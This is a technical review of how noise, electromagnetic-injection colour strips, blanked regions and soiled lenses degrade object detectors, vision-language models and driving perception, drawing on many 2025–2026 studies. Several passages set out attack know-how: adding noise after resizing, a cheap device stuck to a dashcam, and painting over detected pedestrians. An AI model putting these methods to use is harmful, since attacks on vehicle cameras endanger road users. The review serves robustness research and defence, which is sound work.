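Standard benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and its counterpart for object detection, COCO-C, apply noise, blur, weather effects and other damage to well-known picture collections at five severity levels, so that researchers can report "Gaussian noise, level 3". A level has a fixed meaning only within one toolkit, however. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the PSNR that each level produces on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with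 labelled objects. They compared the ImageNet-C noise with "white noise" from a toolkit built for studying how people perceive image quality.

| Severity level | Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | White noise, image-quality toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 dB | 30.2 dB |
| 2 | 19.0 dB | 27.3 dB |
| 3 | 15.8 dB | 25.5 dB |
| 4 | 13.1 dB | 23.4 dB |
| 5 | 10.6 dB | 20.5 dB |

At level 3, the ImageNet-C noise has about nine times the squared error of the image-quality toolkit's noise. Even the toolkit's maximum is milder than level 2 of ImageNet-C. The toolkit's impulse noise had a measured PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels, the value that Becker and colleagues assign to pictures with practically no change. Passing this test at the highest severity would therefore not show that a detector is robust to impulse noise.

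### Object detectors today

Current detectors still perform worse under strong noise. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the widely used detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR steadily lose mAP on COCO images as mixed damage becomes more severe. Becker and colleagues tested the same four and found that the ImageNet-C types of damage generally reduced performance more than those from the image-quality toolkit at the same nominal level, which is unsurprising for noise given the PSNR figures.

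YOLO-World, a detector that finds whatever objects a user names in words, had the worst result. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), its mAP on COCO-C approached zero at high severities of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), level 3 Gaussian noise strongly affected the detector Mask R-CNN even though its backbone was designed to withstand damaged pictures. But the noise also made the detector find a few objects that it had missed in the clean pictures.

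The effect of noise on road scenes depends heavily on the task. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* reports a test of YOLOv8 on stop sign detection under Gaussian noise, where its mAP50 was 70.5 percent. Precision stayed at 95.9 percent but recall was only 63.1 percent, so the detector produced few false detections but missed more than a third of the real signs. For a car approaching a junction, missing a stop sign is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. Applying a median filter raised mAP50 to 94.6 percent.

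The same paper also tested the model that openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Gaussian noise on the part of the image showing that car caused an average error of 0.30 metres at distances up to 20 metres and less farther away, whereas a perturbation computed from the model caused an error of 18 metres at close range. Random noise can therefore have little effect on one model even though it makes another miss a third of the stop signs.

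An intruder would do more harm by adding noise after the picture is resized, just before it reaches the model. Detectors usually shrink a camera picture before analysing it. If the software does this by averaging blocks of three by three pixels, it cuts the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise to a third, from 25 to about 8, and raises the PSNR from 20 to nearly 30 dB. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) notes this effect in its own tests, where the researchers added noise before shrinking the pictures in one dataset and after shrinking them in another.

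### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, seem to tolerate noise better. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially hosted models on geometry and physical reasoning questions about computer-generated scenes, then repeated the questions with Gaussian noise at standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40. At 40 (a PSNR of about 16 dB), Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 percentage points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1, the largest drop of the ten.

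These losses may be small partly because the scenes are clean synthetic drawings, which may remain legible under noise that would hide a distant pedestrian. Some of the weaker models also had little accuracy to lose, because they did only slightly better on the benchmark than a program that always gives the most common answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, had the highest score on clean pictures and kept it under noise. Jawaid and colleagues advise against treating the small differences between models as a precise measure of robustness.

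*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on ordinary photographs from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The strongest shot noise lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the Qwen models, 6 for Molmo, 12 for InternVL and 13 for Gemma. These figures understate the damage because the models could answer many questions without any picture. Gemma's accuracy was 44 points higher with the picture than without it, so shot noise removed nearly 30 percent of the picture's contribution. For Qwen the share was about 11 percent.

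Gaussian noise did much less harm. It wasn't among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models on MMBench, and at its lowest strength average accuracy even rose by a fraction of a point, which is probably chance. But here too, the "high" settings differ in strength. For Gaussian noise, "high" means a standard deviation of 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, or a PSNR of 20 dB, which is milder than level 2 of ImageNet-C. For shot noise, it means a scale of 5. If that is the photon count λ, as in ImageNet-C, the PSNR on a mid-grey picture is about 11 dB. The result therefore doesn't show that shot noise is more harmful at equal strength.

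*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of noise on GLM-5.3, a large language model without vision, after connecting it to a separately trained image encoder through a small adapter. The test was MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures. Moderate noise caused no clear loss. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, presumably an extreme setting on the 0–1 scale, lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. The pictures had raised accuracy by 21.0 points compared with the questions alone, so the noise left the model about as accurate as it would have been without them.

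The table lists the results with known noise strengths in order. The PSNR values for COCO-C were measured on photographs, and the others were calculated for a mid-grey picture.

| Noise | PSNR | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.10 on the 0–1 scale | 20 dB | Nine open-weight models, questions about photographs | Not among the five most harmful kinds of damage |
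| Gaussian, standard deviation 40 on the 0–255 scale | 16 dB | Ten hosted models, questions about synthetic scenes | 0.1 to 6.1 points lost |
| Gaussian, COCO-C level 3 | 16 dB | Mask R-CNN, object detection | Strong effect |
| Shot noise, scale 5 | 11 dB | Nine open-weight models, questions about photographs | About 5 to 13 points lost |
| Gaussian, COCO-C level 5 | 11 dB | YOLO-World, object detection | mAP close to zero |
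| Gaussian, standard deviation 1.0 on the 0–1 scale | 7 dB | GLM-5.3 with adapter, university-level questions | 21.4 points lost |

At similar noise strengths, the detectors did much worse than the models that answer questions. The difference between the tasks probably explains part of this gap. A multiple-choice question often concerns the main subject of a photograph and offers a few possible answers, while a detector must find every object, including small ones, and draw an accurate box around each. Driving depends more on detection, so good results in question answering don't show that a car can find pedestrians in a noisy picture.

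### Why people see through noise and networks don't

People could still recognise the teapot that Google's service labelled "Biology". Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the human visual system, which smooths out very fine detail. Averaging n neighbouring pixels divides the standard deviation of Gaussian noise by √n, so averaging a block of 25 pixels reduces a standard deviation of 25 to 5. Neural networks also combine neighbouring pixels, but don't necessarily get the same benefit.

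One reason may be that noise creates false edges. Many filters in a network's first layers respond to edges, and the simplest of these subtracts one pixel from the next. On a blank wall the result should be zero. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25, the result varies randomly with a standard deviation of 25 × √2, or about 35, which is as large as the response to a faint real edge. Many networks then set all negative responses to zero, so the errors no longer cancel out. The average response on the blank wall rises from 0 to about 14, and averaging in later layers can't bring it back to 0.

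The arithmetic holds for a single filter, but there is little direct evidence that false edges cause a whole network's errors. Goodman and Wei published the first-layer features that VGG19, an older image classifier, extracts from a noisy picture of a cat. These features show the disturbance, but not whether it leads to the wrong label.

If the average response of many filters shifts, later layers receive features with different statistics from those in training. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions that many vision-language models use to process images. As common kinds of damage became more severe, CLIP's internal representations of pictures moved closer together, both within and between classes. The part of the system that distinguishes a bus from a lorry, for example, then receives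 more similar inputs for the two. The measurements show that feature statistics change with the severity of the damage, but they don't show that this change causes the mistakes.

Experiments that change the model but not the noisy pictures provide stronger evidence. *VLOD-TTA* adjusts a small part of YOLO-World to the pictures the model receives during use, which improved detection considerably on COCO-C, most of all under moderate damage. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds a denoising task to the training of a vision-language model. Under the most severe noise, the ordinary version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 61.9 to 57.4 percent on a set of questions about photographs, while the version with the extra training fell from 63.5 to 60.4 percent. Both versions received the same damaged pictures, so the noise can't have erased all the information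 that the ordinary version failed to use. The gain was modest, though, and most of the loss remained.

These results fit the view that noise does harm largely because noisy pictures differ from the training data. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) likewise presumes that vision-language models withstand many common kinds of damage because their enormous training sets already contain plenty of such pictures. It lists noise among the kinds of damage that affect the models more.

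Hosseini and colleagues found that Google's service returned mostly the original labels once they filtered out the noise, without changing the model. They argue that this works because filtering makes a picture more like natural images, in which neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. But filtering also removes the false edges, so it would help whether the mistakes come from those edges or from the model's unfamiliarity with noisy pictures. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to test a model trained on noisy pictures from the start. If it still made mistakes at noise levels where people can recognise the picture, unfamiliarity could not be the whole cause.

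## Inserted lines and lost rows

In the attacks that Kyrkou and colleagues describe, software draws lines over a finished picture, replacing the pixels under each line with a chosen colour and leaving the rest unchanged. A black line two pixels thick across a picture 1,080 rows high hides 0.2 percent of it. If the rest of the picture is mid-grey, the PSNR is still 33 dB. A car behind the line remains almost entirely visible, so detectors can usually tolerate thin lines.

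Radio interference on the link between sensor and processor can produce a colour strip, a horizontal band of false colour that may be hundreds of rows high. Losing just two rows of raw data is enough to cause one. If rows 301 and 601 go missing, objects in the 299 rows between them (nearly 28 percent of the picture) keep their shapes but take on the wrong colours.

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji et al., 2023) explained the purple stripes that owners of iPhones, Google Pixels and Raspberry Pi cameras had complained about for years. The researchers exposed one part of a camera at a time to interference while shielding the rest, and stripes appeared only when the interference reached the link between the sensor and the receiving chip. The engineers responsible for the chip's software confirmed that it discarded faulty rows and moved later ones up. One raw file that should have held 384,000 bytes was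 3,072 bytes short, or nearly four rows.

### One lost row, then another

Suppose the cyclist's red jacket, with raw values of 180 for red, 40 for green and 35 for blue, fills an eight-row Bayer image. The odd rows hold green and red values (GRGR), and the even rows hold blue and green values (BGBG).

The receiver discards row 3, so every later row moves up one position. The demosaicing software has no record of the loss and still processes the third position as GRGR. That position now holds the BGBG values of row 4, so the software reads blue values as green and green values as red. It processes the fourth position as BGBG, but that position now holds the GRGR values of row 5, so it reads green as blue and red as green. The same errors continue to the bottom of the picture.

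If the receiver also discards row 6, rows 7 and 8 move up two places instead of one. This puts a GRGR row back where the software expects one, so the colours are right again from the fifth position down.

| Position in the picture | Row that ends up there | Values the sensor measured | How the software reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | G 40, R 180 | G 40, R 180 |
| 2 | 2 | B 35, G 40 | B 35, G 40 |
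| 3 | 4 | B 35, G 40 | **G 35, R 40** |
| 4 | 5 | G 40, R 180 | **B 40, G 180** |
| 5 | 7 | G 40, R 180 | G 40, R 180 |
| 6 | 8 | B 35, G 40 | B 35, G 40 |

The last two positions have no rows left to fill them, so they hold data from another frame.

On an evenly coloured surface with true values R, G and B, the software reads the following values inside the strip:

red = G, green = (R + B) / 2, blue = G

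The jacket has a red value of 40, an average green value of about 108 and a blue value of 40, so it looks green. A green lawn turns purple because its high green value is now read as both red and blue.

Greys keep their colour if their three values are equal, as Jiang and colleagues showed on a colour chart. In raw data, however, green values are usually higher than red and blue ones, which the camera later corrects through white balance. A grey road might have raw values of 60 for red, 100 for green and 70 for blue. White balance multiplies red by 100/60 and blue by 100/70 to bring all three to 100. Inside a strip, the software reads 100, 65 and 100, and the same correction turns these into 167, 65 and 143. This is probably why the strips look purple in most scenes.

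A row has false colours if the receiver has discarded an odd number of rows above it. Losing two neighbouring rows does not affect the colours and only moves the rest of the picture up slightly. If none of the lost rows are neighbours, each successive pair produces a strip of false colours between them. If the number of lost rows is odd, the last one produces a strip that runs to the bottom of the picture.

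The receiver's response to the errors therefore does more damage than the errors themselves. If the receiver had kept the faulty row, only that row of the picture would have been bad. Filling the gap with a copy of the row two places above would also have kept the colours in order.

Discarding rows also leaves the frame too short, so the picture ends with rows from the previous frame that are still in memory. If interference also destroys the end-of-frame marker, the receiver keeps writing and adds rows from the next frame. Nobody would notice two such rows, but after heavy losses the picture combines two different moments. In Jiang and colleagues' published examples, this made people disappear from some pictures and appear in others.

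### Simulating lost rows

Photographing real attacks is slow, at an average of 96 seconds per picture, and no public collection of such pictures in raw form existed. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues therefore wrote a program that reproduces the damage in about half a second. It works as follows:

1. Take a raw image and choose which rows to lose, with no two of them next to each other.
2. Sort the chosen rows from bottom to top, so that removing one doesn't change the numbers of those still to go.
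3. Remove each row and close the gap.
4. Add the same number of rows at the bottom to restore the original height. Copies of the image's first rows can stand in for the start of the next frame.
5. Reconstruct the colour picture as usual and pass it to the perception model.

To test the program, the researchers displayed 100 COCO photographs on a monitor and photographed them with and without interference. The camera doesn't report which rows it has lost, so they subtracted each attacked raw image from its clean counterpart. The strips showed up as bright bands whose edges revealed the missing rows. They then removed the same rows from the clean image and compared the result with the real attack.

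| Comparison | SSIM, raw images | SSIM, reconstructed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean photographs of the same scene | about 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Simulated and real attack, same rows lost | about 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Simulated and real attack, rows chosen at random | about 0.5 | 0.67 |

Camera noise keeps even two clean photographs from reaching an SSIM of 1, so for raw images the simulation was about as close to the real attack as it could be. Average SSIM was at least 0.84 across four sensor models and a range of attack conditions. This is good evidence that lost rows cause the strips, but it doesn't show that the program can predict an attack, because the researchers took the positions of the lost rows from the attacked pictures.

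They also compared how real and simulated strips affected eleven object detectors and a similar range of segmentation models. Accuracy fell as the number of strips grew, whether the strips were real or simulated, and no statistical test showed a significant difference between the two types. Because there were so few models and their accuracy varied widely, the tests could have missed a modest difference.

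### How much damage the strips do

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues then added 1 to 20 strips at random positions to pictures from standard datasets. These datasets contain finished pictures, so another program first converted them back to approximate raw data. The researchers tested five tasks, including instance segmentation, in which the model outlines each object separately.

| Task and score | Model | Change | Clean | With strips |
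|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mAP50 | Mask R-CNN | −51% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| | DETR | −51% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| | YOLOv8 | −19% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Instance segmentation, mAP50 | Mask R-CNN | −53% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| | SOLOv2 | −49% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| | RTMDet | −10% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Image classification, accuracy | ResNet50 | −31% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| | ViT | −21% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | Inception v3 | −16% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
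| Face recognition, accuracy | FaceNet | −22% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | ArcFace | −9% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| | AdaFace | −6% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Depth estimation, SSIM | BTS | −1% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | DPT | −1% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| | Depth Anything | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The researchers think detection and segmentation suffered most because these models also have to locate or outline objects, which gives the damage more ways to cause an error. That can't be the whole explanation, because RTMDet, which outlines objects, lost less than any of the classifiers, and YOLOv8 lost far less than Mask R-CNN on the same task. Training may account for some of the difference. Developers commonly train YOLO models and RTMDet on pictures with randomly altered colours, which could prepare them for false colours, though the study didn't test this. Fine-tuning detectors on simulated strips does recover part of the loss.

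The depth results look better than they should. The researchers scored the depth maps only where the dataset provides a true distance, so errors elsewhere didn't count, and they warn that this may understate the danger in real use. Another limitation is that SSIM measures how similar two depth maps look, not how many metres off the model was in estimating the distance to the car ahead.

Road scenes show a similar gap between tasks. Liao and colleagues simulated strips on 10,000 driving pictures by swapping colour values in the finished pictures. They tested three models that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area at the same time. The table gives the results for one of them, HybridNets, in clear weather.

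| Strips | Vehicle detection, mAP50 | Drivable area, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| 13 to 20 | 0.250 | 0.790 |

With the most strips, the model lost two thirds of its detection score but only 13 percent of its drivable-area score. A road is a large, mostly continuous surface, so a model can mislabel part of it and still have a high IoU. But a high IoU can hide dangerous mistakes. In one example, the model marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack.

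Detection suffered most on highways, where the three models lost an average of 22 percent with up to 6 strips and 71 percent with 13 or more. On city streets they lost 10 and 59 percent. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered streets make models rely on finer details, which makes them less sensitive to the strips. Highways may also have more distant vehicles, which look small in the picture.

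### Why reported success rates vary so much

Some studies report an attack's success rate instead of a loss in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 street pictures on a monitor, filmed them with three cameras and added a single strip to each. The attack succeeded in 82.7 percent of cases against YOLOv3, 85.7 percent against YOLOv4, 93.4 percent against YOLOv5 and 98.5 percent against Faster R-CNN. It succeeded against two face detectors in 80.4 and 76.3 percent of cases.

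These figures sound worse than the losses in mAP because an attack counted as a success if it hid, created or changed at least one object. In a street with twenty cars, losing the most distant one counted as much as losing all twenty. On average, the attack hid an object in 77 percent of cases, created one in 60 percent and changed an object's class in 28 percent. The success rate also can't reflect further harm once almost every picture contains an error. In another test, using ten strips instead of one raised it only from 93.1 to 97.3 percent, although more strips did far more damage in the experiments of Liao and colleagues.

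*Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* reports both the drop in mAP and the attack success rate, and one can rise while the other falls. The researchers attacked a camera on a bridge over a road and collected 94 pairs of clean and damaged pictures. The standard YOLOv8 fell from an mAP of 26.9 to 21.0 percent, and the attack succeeded on 85 percent of the pictures. After fine-tuning on clean pictures from the same place, YOLOv8 fell further, from 68.0 to 31.1 percent, but the attack succeeded on only 60 percent of the pictures. The fine-tuned detector had more accuracy to lose, but it did better on damaged pictures than the standard version.

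Across all the detectors in that study, the attack's success rate ranged from 5.3 to 86.7 percent. It was lowest against a fine-tuned Co-DETR, whose mAP fell only from 90.3 to 88.4 percent. The success rates cover all 94 pairs, so the fine-tuned models had probably seen clean versions of the test scenes, which would make them look more robust than they are. The researchers attribute Co-DETR's robustness to its transformer design, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other. But DETR is also a transformer, and it lost half its mAP in the simulation. Of the other two detectors, Faster R-CNN often didn't select small objects for further analysis, and YOLOv8 mistook strips for trucks.

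The range of success rates is even wider for robots. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and instructions into movements of a robot arm. They tested 8, 12 and 16 colour strips, and frames in which 10 to 30 percent of the picture was out of place. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues put the success rates in that work at 0.8 to 84 percent. A single success rate for colour strips would therefore mean little without the model, the task and the definition of success.

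### Coloured bands without lost rows

Interference can also tint a picture without making the receiver discard anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands across the whole scene. The researchers suspect, but haven't established, that the interference acts on the sensor's electrical signal before it becomes digital. If they are right, a checksum computed afterwards would match the corrupted values, so the receiver would accept every row.

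The researchers tested six detectors on 93 street scenes displayed on a screen. The four YOLO models lost between 14 and 18 percent of their mAP50. YOLOv5's mAP50 fell from 0.775 to 0.632, and its recall dropped from 0.719 to 0.513, so it missed nearly half the objects. DETR lost 9 percent of its mAP50 and Faster R-CNN lost 5 percent.

This nearly reverses the order in the row-loss simulation, where YOLOv8 held up much better than DETR and Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN. The difference may come from the kind of damage or from model size, since the rainbow test used the smallest available versions of the YOLO models but a Faster R-CNN with a large backbone. Neither study shows that one type of detector is generally safer against radio interference.

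### From the laboratory to the street

The interference has worked only at very short distances. Jiang and colleagues attacked eight cameras, including two dashcams, a smartphone and a surveillance camera. In their standard set-up, the maximum range was between 1.5 and 8.2 centimetres, depending on the camera. A more directional antenna extended the range to just over 30 centimetres. For the bridge pictures, the transmitter was about 2 centimetres from the camera's cable. None of the eight was the built-in camera of a driver-assistance system. Such cameras may have better shielding or handle faulty rows differently.

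An attacker could avoid the distance problem by attaching a device to the camera. Jiang and colleagues built a battery-powered one for less than $40, far below the usual cost of radio attacks, and stuck it to the back of a car's dashcam. In the resulting pictures, Faster R-CNN missed cars, classified one as a boat and detected a person who wasn't there. The attacker would have to get into the car first, perhaps during a wash or repair.

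Hiding one particular object is harder than spoiling the picture. Jiang and colleagues did this in the laboratory by searching a simulation for the strip positions and widths that fooled the detector, which makes the result an adversarial example. In practice, the attacker would need to see the camera's output and time the interference to match each frame. Even then, automatic exposure changes can shift the colours enough to alter the outcome.

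The simulation starts from a list of lost rows and can't calculate which rows a given signal would destroy. It can therefore measure the harm from ten strips, but not how likely an attacker is to produce them. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues also relied mainly on one demosaicing method and left out much of the noise reduction, tone correction and compression that real cameras apply. Those steps, which manufacturers keep secret, could make the strips more or less harmful.

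Real interference can also leave traces that the simulation omits. Zhang, Yang and colleagues observed scattered noisy dots as well as strips. They also found that the attack disturbs the sensor's optically black pixels, which a detection system can monitor.

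## Blanked regions and covered lenses

A blanked region removes both the colours and the shapes of objects from part of the picture, whereas a colour strip gives objects the wrong colours but leaves their shapes visible. The blanked region can come from software that paints a uniform rectangle over part of the frame, or from mud on the lens that hides part of the street.

Noise usually leaves traces of the scene. Averaging neighbouring pixels weakens Gaussian noise, and when salt-and-pepper noise erases a pixel, its neighbours usually have values close to the original. In a blanked region, however, every pixel has the same value regardless of the scene.

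If two streets differ only in a pedestrian who stands where the blank falls, their blanked pictures are identical. Any program that works from that picture alone must therefore treat both streets alike, however good its network or filter is. Telling them apart requires data from another frame, camera or sensor.

This argument applies only to things that are completely hidden. If the blank covers a car's door but not its wheels, the rest of the picture still shows that a car is there. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which uses damaged pictures to train vision-language models, notes that blacking out patches removes meaning more effectively than even heavy pixel noise. This observation is based on looking at examples rather than on a measurement.

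### How dirt on a lens differs from a digital blank

A digital blank is opaque, has sharp edges and can move from frame to frame. Dirt on a lens is out of focus, often lets some light through and stays in the same place.

The blur occurs because light from each point in the scene enters across the whole width of the lens opening before converging on one pixel. If the opening is 3 millimetres wide, a 1-millimetre speck blocks at most (1/3)², or 11 percent, of the light heading for any pixel, so it causes a faint dark smudge. To black out part of the picture completely, the attacker needs something wider than the opening, such as tape or a thick lump of mud, and even then the edges are soft.

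Simulations imitate these properties. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) draw dark spots with soft edges and adjustable opacity, and keep them in the same place throughout a video. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) takes the shapes of real dirt from WoodScape, a collection of pictures from soiled car cameras, and blurs the areas under them to imitate a thin film of fog or moisture. Such a film lowers contrast but leaves some information about the scene, so the argument about the two identical pictures doesn't fully apply to it.

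Weather alone often blocks a camera's view. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates that rain, fog, sleet or snow covered at least part of the view in about half of the 35,000 frames in K-Radar, a driving dataset with a lot of bad weather. It estimates that the view was partly covered in 7,500 frames, heavily covered in 4,800 and completely hidden in 4,900. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that people who label soiled pictures often disagree about how severe the soiling is, so the boundaries between these groups are uncertain.

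### Placement matters more than area

Take a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, with a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high standing well away from the edges. An attacker's program places a blank of 100 by 100 pixels at random. If the blank has to stay inside the picture, its top left corner can lie anywhere in an area of 900 by 400 pixels. To cover the pedestrian completely, the corner must fall in an area of only 100 − 30 = 70 by 100 − 80 = 20 pixels:

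P = (70 × 20) / (900 × 400) ≈ 0.4 percent

The chance that at least one of n independent blanks covers the whole pedestrian is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance for a single blank. For forty blanks, this is about 14 percent, although they hide roughly half the picture, allowing for overlaps. Several blanks may also cover the pedestrian together, which raises the chance that the pedestrian is hidden. An attacker who can see the frame needs only one blank, covering 2 percent of the picture.

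Partial cover is much more likely. A single random blank touches the pedestrian 6.5 percent of the time, and with forty blanks, at least one touches the pedestrian 93 percent of the time. Scattering blanks at random therefore mostly produces partly hidden pedestrians, which a good detector may still find.

An attacker can choose which region to blank without knowing the car's perception model. The attacker's software could find pedestrians with any freely available detector and paint over them, which would hide them from every model that received the image. This is still image deterioration, although the software has to read each frame as well as change it. If the attacker instead tried many positions and kept the one that made the car's model fail, the result would be an adversarial example. A patch with a pattern computed from the model would also be an adversarial example.

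An attacker using mud can't see the frame, but can guess that road users rarely appear in the sky and aim for the middle of the lens. The mud stays in place while the scene moves. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a pedestrian who is 80 pixels tall at 25 metres is 100 pixels tall at 20 metres, and from then on is too tall for the blank in the example to cover. A fixed blank may therefore delay detection without preventing it, whereas software can move and enlarge a blank in every frame.

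### How networks cope with missing patches

*Growing to See* (2026) tested a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. The researchers trained it with the DINOv3 method, then replaced parts of 12,419 photographs with a uniform average colour. The network classified 85.3 percent of the intact photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.4 percent when everything except the main object was hidden, and to 33.2 percent when only the object was hidden. The last figure probably overstates how well the network classifies without the object, because the blanks followed the object's outline and left its silhouette visible.

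Segmentation gave the opposite result. Hiding the largest region in a scene lowered mean IoU from 44.7 to 34.4 percent, while hiding everything else lowered it to 11.8 percent. A segmentation model has to label the whole scene, not just identify the main object as a classifier does. When the researchers hid random patches, classification accuracy fell little until most of the image was hidden, while segmentation worsened steadily.

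Accuracy on clean pictures is a poor predictor of robustness to blanked regions. *Growing to See* also compared two networks that were trained differently but had nearly the same clean accuracy, 78.8 and 79.7 percent. With half the patches missing, one kept about 52 percent of its accuracy and the other about 75 percent.

A network can also fail when the picture still contains enough information. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out a random half of the square patches in ImageNet pictures. DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 70 percent correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, got 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Both received equally damaged pictures, so the black squares themselves must have misled ResNet50. The test may have favoured the transformer, since the squares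 lined up with the patches it uses and left the other patches untouched.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found that scattered damage was worse than solid blanks of the same total area. They covered between 0 and 100 percent of each picture with grey and averaged the accuracy over all levels, as a share of clean accuracy. One of the stronger models scored 78.9 percent with bars, large blocks and grid squares, but only 61.3 percent with small dots and streaks that imitated snow and rain.

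That result need not contradict the information-loss argument, even though dots leave intact pixels all around them. The argument is about what the best possible program could recover, and the experiment tested only one network. The vehicles in the pictures were also large enough that a bar hid only part of them, while a distant pedestrian behind the same bar could disappear entirely.

Transformers had the largest advantage over convolutional networks when the damage was scattered. Of two CLIP models with the same accuracy on clean pictures, the transformer scored 60.0 percent under simulated snow and the convolutional network scored 38.2 percent. With grid squares they scored 64.5 and 48.9 percent, but when a single solid blank slid across the picture, the transformer led by only 74.8 to 72.2 percent. The test set had only about 30 pictures for each of 18 vehicle types, so small differences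 in score are weak evidence.

These relative scores can also mislead. Training a new final layer on military vehicles raised one model's clean accuracy from 55.6 to 88.0 percent but lowered its snow score from 54.0 to 36.0 percent. Multiplying clean accuracy by the snow score gives the average accuracy under snow, which was about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. Snow removed a larger share of the model's accuracy after the training, but the model was no worse than before at recognising vehicles in snow.

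### Soiled lenses, and what other sensors can supply

In one of the few road tests with a real obstruction, *VALISENS* (2025) measured a YOLO detector's performance with a leaf covering part of the lens. The detector's mAP was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with the leaf. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 samples, so part of the difference could be due to the scenes.

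Most other studies add the dirt digitally. Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, damaged the images from all six cameras on a car and used a model to mark vehicles on a top-down map of the surroundings. The table shows the IoU for vehicles.

| Damage | Cameras only | Cameras, radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|
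| None | 47.4% | 64.5% |
| Boxes where two cameras' views overlap | 45.3% | 62.8% |
| Boxes at random positions | 40.6% | 58.3% |
| Blurred dirt patterns | 34.3% | 54.5% |

Boxes in the overlapping areas did the least harm, perhaps because the neighbouring camera helped, or because those areas lie at the edges of the pictures, where a box may hide fewer vehicles. The dirt patterns did the most harm even though they only blurred the picture, probably because they covered more of it. With radar and lidar added, the model did better with dirty lenses than with clean cameras alone.

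*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same university, applied similar patterns to 3D object detection. Soiling lowered mAP from 35.6 to 20.9 percent with cameras alone, but only from 68.5 to 65.7 percent with cameras and lidar. Lidar alone scored 64.7 percent, so clean cameras added 3.8 points and soiled cameras added 1.0. Soiling therefore removed about three quarters of the cameras' contribution, and the combined system did well mainly because it relied little on the cameras for this task. Lidar can't replace cameras for reading a traffic light, because it can't detect the light's colour.

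Neighbouring cameras can replace a lost view only in part. In *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026), losing the left side camera roughly halved mAP in every model. In *M²-Occ*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a missing camera's view from the areas it shares with its neighbours. The task was to label every small cube of space around the car. Without the rear camera, the method raised IoU from 23.5 to 27.9 percent for occupied space and from 28.1 to 34.2 percent for road surface, but lowered it from 8.7 to 6.0 percent for pedestrians. A pedestrian in the gap may not appear in either neighbouring view, whereas a road continues from one view into the next. Pedestrian scores did rise when the researchers added the same method to a different model.

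Soiling does much less harm when a task doesn't depend on particular objects. Hefny and colleagues tested programs that work out a camera's position by following landmarks. On an outdoor drive, 150 simulated spots raised the position error of ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program, by 1 percent. Indoors, its error rose almost sixfold, but only from 1 to 6 centimetres. Such a program can use any landmarks that remain visible, whereas a car has to detect the pedestrian in front of it.

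### REVIVE: the damage

Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, studied vandalised camera lenses and ways of repairing the pictures. They covered 10 to 30 percent of street pictures from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, with five synthetic patterns:

- scattered specks, like splattered paint
- a square in the centre, like a sticker
- a band at the top, like paint or a cover
- a band at the bottom, like mud
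- squares at random positions within chosen areas

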